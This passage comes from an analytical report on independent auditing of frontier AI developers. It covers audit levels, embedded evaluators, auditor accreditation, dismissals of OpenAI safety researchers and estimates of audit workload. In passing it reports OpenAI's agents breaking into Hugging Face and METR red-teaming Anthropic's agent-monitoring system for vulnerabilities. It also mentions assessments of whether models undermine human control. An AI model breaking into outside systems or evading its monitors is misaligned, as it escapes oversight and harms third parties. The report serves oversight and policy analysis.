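The absence of disasters is also weak evidence. If a fraud on the scale of PIP came to light once in 20 years on average, there would be about a 50% chance of going 13 years without another, even if unannounced audits had no effect. During that time the EU also tightened its supervision of notified bodies and rewrote its device rules, so a real improvement could have come from any of these changes.

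A single case can still disprove a general claim. PIP shows that repeated clean audits do not rule out serious fraud, and New York shows that a regulator can enforce a law for two years without knowing whom it covers. Both lessons apply to AI even if developers are more honest than PIP. A regulator cannot use these cases to estimate how often such failures would occur among AI developers, or how many a particular remedy would prevent.

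Better evidence would require planning before a rule changes. In 2013 the European Commission could have asked notified bodies to begin unannounced audits at a randomly chosen half of manufacturers and extend them to the rest two years later. Comparing the two groups would have shown what the unannounced audits added. A country that introduces audits for hundreds of smaller AI companies could still stagger them in this way.

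## Assessments of frontier developers so far

No frontier developer faces anything like the regular inspections that American audit firms and European device makers undergo. Outside assessors come by invitation, usually under a private contract, and the developer decides what they may see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the field as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had the same access as an ordinary user. It also found that developers' reports sometimes left out the evaluators' methods or even their names, and that companies often changed a system after an evaluation without letting outsiders reassess it.

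At least one frontier developer has also been certified. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Like any such certificate, it covers the company's management system rather than Claude itself. Outsiders learn about the models themselves from a handful of specialist evaluators.

### What assessors examined in 2026

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that studies whether AI systems could escape human control, has carried out many of these assessments. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, examine its internal records. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three had two days on site at first and returned twice, for six days in all. They therefore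 spent at most 18 audit-days on the premises, though they also worked elsewhere.

The three-person team could not read all the material, so it gave much of the analysis to AI agents. The team acknowledged in its report that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Even if the team checked every finding it published, it could not know what the agents had overlooked.

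Narrower assignments have suited small teams better. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October it published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, where one METR employee and one from Redwood also worked for three weeks. At five days a week, the two exercises took about 15 and 30 audit-days. A successful attack is easy to demonstrate, so the developer can hardly dispute the result, but the exercises do not show how many vulnerabilities remain.

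METR has also reviewed developers' written arguments. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report with a section on AI systems that automate AI research. METR (2026) concluded that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. The review shows that an evaluator can publicly contradict a company that gives it access, at least when the company tolerates it.

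OpenAI kept more control over METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It gave METR the final model, a version without the usual safeguards, and the model's raw chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before answering). But METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary, so readers cannot tell whether METR would have written the same summary without that condition.

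METR came fairly close to auditing several developers against a common standard when it assessed, between 16 February and 16 March 2026, the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' intentions. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, except where the text notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions. A statement like this lets readers know whether the missing passages could change the result, without revealing what they contain.

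Some problems remain even with better access. Alex Mallen of Redwood said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative about situations outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, added that results become less reliable as evaluators move from single models to groups of interacting agents. The Hugging Face incident involved such a group.

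### Four levels of assurance

An evaluator can be right about the model it tested and still give a false impression of the company. For example, a team might find a public chatbot safe but never learn that employees use a more capable version with fewer restrictions. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, because the reader mistakes a part for the whole. It can also happen when the company loosens a filter after the audit, when safe components become dangerous in combination, or when the company protects its public product well but not the servers that store its model weights.

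They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how many of these errors an audit has ruled out. The table gives their estimates of cost and feasibility as of January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through its programming interface, and some internal documents | Most of the company's statements | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
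| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Samples of training and test logs, records of computing use, full safety documents, interviews in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, including their weights, and any process or decision the auditor wants to examine | That the monitoring equipment works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
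| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything in AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor runs its own tests for dangerous capabilities and reads what the company provides. At AAL-2, it also repeats some of the company's internal tests, checks that customers are using the model it examined, and compares written policies with what staff do. Audits at both levels can reveal mistakes and negligence but are much less likely to reveal fraud, so a developer as dishonest as the breast implant maker PIP might well pass at either level.

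An AAL-3 auditor follows major training runs and releases as they happen, and someone other than the developer has to pay. AAL-4 is designed for the case where a rich and determined company tries to cheat. Several teams with no shared dependencies would check the same facts, and employees could earn bounties for reporting hidden training runs. Brundage and colleagues think this level may be necessary to verify an agreement between the United States and China. They consider AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible with the methods available in January 2026. Both of the later dates in the table depend on heavy investment starting soon.

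They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits. For that review, METR (2025) used unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

In practice, the scale is weakened by combining in each level several things that often vary independently in real engagements. The Hugging Face investigators saw sensitive internal records but had only six days on site, while a longer assessment may allow the auditor to see much less. A single number would not show that difference, so audit reports should also state the time, access and restrictions separately. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the costs are loose estimates. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce,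 which would gain work and influence if developers adopted the paper's recommendations.

### Who would check the auditors

National accreditation bodies already examine certification bodies that audit AI management systems. Brundage and colleagues want a separate accreditation programme for auditors of frontier AI. Its basic certificate would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and auditors could add endorsements in subjects such as biosecurity, cybersecurity or alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend). An organisation would qualify through its certified staff and quality controls. People without accreditation could still do technical work under a lead auditor, and extra training would bring in academic researchers who already have many of the necessary skills.

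Under the proposal, a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects American auditors of listed companies, would oversee the AI auditors. It would write auditing standards subject to government approval, inspect audits, fine auditors and revoke accreditation. It could also give a second auditor the same access as the first and check whether both reach the same conclusion. This would provide the evidence on agreement between auditors that AI auditing still lacks.

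One objection to accrediting auditors now is that, if experts still disagree about how to test a model, an exam may certify knowledge of methods that will soon be obsolete. Brundage and colleagues accept that rigid standards turn into box-ticking, but note that loose ones let companies shop for a lenient opinion. They propose keeping the goals of an audit fixed while letting the methods change. A new programme could probably test auditors on independence, record-keeping and the handling of secrets from the start, and leave most questions of technique to the auditor.

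The small number of frontier developers also makes it harder for auditors to stay independent. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their fees. An auditor that worked only for five frontier developers and charged them equally would get 20% of its fees from each. It would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay below 15%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the threshold may have to be higher for AI, or that auditors could take other work. But other work for the same developers would create a new conflict.

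Many people with the right expertise have worked for a frontier developer or own shares in one. The paper proposes barring lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, but letting other team members take part if they disclose their holdings. This exception is probably necessary while experts are scarce.

The supervising body could itself come under the influence of the industry or a government. The paper proposes several sources of funding, many board members from outside AI and auditing, and appointments by more than one government. These measures would make the body harder to capture but slower to set up, and each government might want a different standard.

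### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go beyond occasional reviews. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said on 12 September that his company would do the same. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for weeks or months, with access similar to an employee's.

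Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture therefore does not meet the standard proposed by a group of evaluators, who argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer.

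METR's arrangement is more independent. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

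OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for access, conversations with staff, conflicts of interest and publication. The table compares five of the arrangements at the two companies.

| Arrangement | Task | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people. Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. |
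| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Narrow scope. SecureBio needs approval to publish. |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control | Six people for four months. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks on site. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. |
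| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Access to one training run. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader assessment. |

The fourth OpenAI assessor, Goodfire, analyses the internal workings of models. It will publish some findings but will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it resembles a technical contractor more than an auditor.

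Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly. That right matters because Apollo may not publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Employees therefore cannot report a problem to Apollo in confidence. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors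 can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that an assessment is not independent if the company has the final say on much of what outsiders investigate. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements as a start but finds they fall well short of Altman's promise. He also points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An Illinois auditor will have to check this from 2028.

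Anthropic's terms are clearly better for METR, but Anthropic also decides whom to invite and on what terms. Earlier the same week, Reuters reported that both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. The difference in terms also makes the two companies hard to compare. If METR reported more problems at Anthropic than at OpenAI, the most likely explanation might be that it could see more at Anthropic. Ranking the results would first require a shared standard for access.

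### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at OpenAI. He said the company told him, only verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing intellectual property, and the researchers wrote in a joint letter that he had removed sensitive details from material before passing it on, according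 to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). All three believe the stated reasons were a pretext and that OpenAI punished them for their safety work.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, refers to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". The company denied that the dismissals were related to raising concerns, and agreed with the letter's call to preserve people's ability to monitor what models are thinking.

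Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because OpenAI has not published the evidence and the researchers say they have not seen it. Both accounts could also be true, since someone whose job is to brief an evaluator may break a confidentiality rule while doing it. Whatever happened, other employees may now hesitate to speak to evaluators. This would weaken interviews at every level of assurance, and auditors would find it hard to measure the loss because they would not know what employees were too afraid to tell them.

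A written rule on what employees may tell an assessor would protect both sides. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. OpenAI's agreements a month later included some of these measures, but the requirement for prior approval hinders private interviews.

### People, money and coverage

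Outside evaluation has become better funded. METR said in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It takes no payment for its evaluations, but its *Featured Research* discloses that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. An AAL-2 audit is estimated to cost at least $1 million, so $71 million would pay for about 70 audits at most, and METR also has to fund its research.

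Donations to evaluators may not last, and METR is unusually successful at raising them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Anthropic is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money, which would make the evaluators dependent on donors rather than on the developer.

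Skilled people are probably scarcer than money for these assessments. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, and that just reading its internal documents would take most of their time. He still preferred six to none, and thought the real test was whether Anthropic would add evaluators as its models became more capable.

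Giving more evaluators deep access also gives attackers more organisations to target. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but an accreditation programme would have to examine evaluators' security as well as their technical skill.

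Governments have evaluators too, in the EU AI Office, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can recruit and keep enough specialists to do most of the auditing, and want governments to supervise private auditors instead. British officials also depend on developers' cooperation, however many staff they have. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the British institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

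The developers that most need checking may not be the ones that give evaluators access. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies from outside, gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, none of which took part in METR's exercise with four developers. The index gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its varied work with external testers. A company that refuses evaluators may lose points in such an index, but it avoids the embarrassing findings they might publish.

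### A rough estimate of the audit-days needed

The engagements so far allow a rough estimate of the effort needed for a yearly audit at about the depth of AAL-2. An audit modelled on Apollo's pilot at OpenAI would take six people four months, or about 80 working days each, for a total of 480 audit-days. Each major release would then need a re-check as large as the October exercise at OpenAI, in which two people worked for three weeks, or 30 audit-days. With four major releases a year, a developer would need 480 + 4 × 30 = 600 audit-days.

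A lighter audit, closer to AAL-1, might take three people four weeks, or 60 audit-days. Two re-checks of ten audit-days each would bring the total to 80 a year. The table compares giving every developer the full audit with giving it only to the five most advanced. It assumes an auditor works 200 days a year.

| Developers | Full audit for all | Auditors needed | Full audit for five, lighter audit for the rest | Auditors needed |
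|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,000 audit-days | 15 | 3,000 audit-days | 15 |
| 15 | 9,000 audit-days | 45 | 3,800 audit-days | 19 |
| 50 | 30,000 audit-days | 150 | 6,600 audit-days | 33 |

These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Apollo is examining only whether models try to undermine control, but Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. If each kind required a team like Apollo's, the yearly total per developer would be 4 × 480 + 120 = 2,040 audit-days, and five developers would need 51 auditors instead of 15. The total would be lower if teams could share documents and interviews.

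Even the smaller figure is far above what certification rules would produce. By Sensiba's numbers, the first management-system audit of a 150-person laboratory takes 17.5 audit-days, and the 600 assumed here is about 34 times as many.

Tripling the number of major releases, from four to 12 a year, would increase the full audit by only 40%, to 840 audit-days. The timing may be harder to manage than the total, because each re-check lasts three weeks and a developer with monthly releases would have one in progress for 36 weeks of the year. If several developers released competing models in the same week, their auditors would all be busy at once.

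The calculation leaves out travel, training and supervision. If the supervising body had another team repeat a random tenth of the audits, fully auditing five developers would take about 300 audit-days a year on top of the original 3,000. That is a small addition for what the repeats could reveal about the original audits.

Recruiting 15 auditors for five developers seems achievable, since Anthropic and OpenAI between them have already announced two teams of six. Recruiting 150 would be much harder, so a scheme for 50 developers would almost certainly have to vary the depth of its audits. AI agents could reduce the reading, but the Hugging Face investigators' experience suggests that people would need to spend much of the time saved checking the agents' work.
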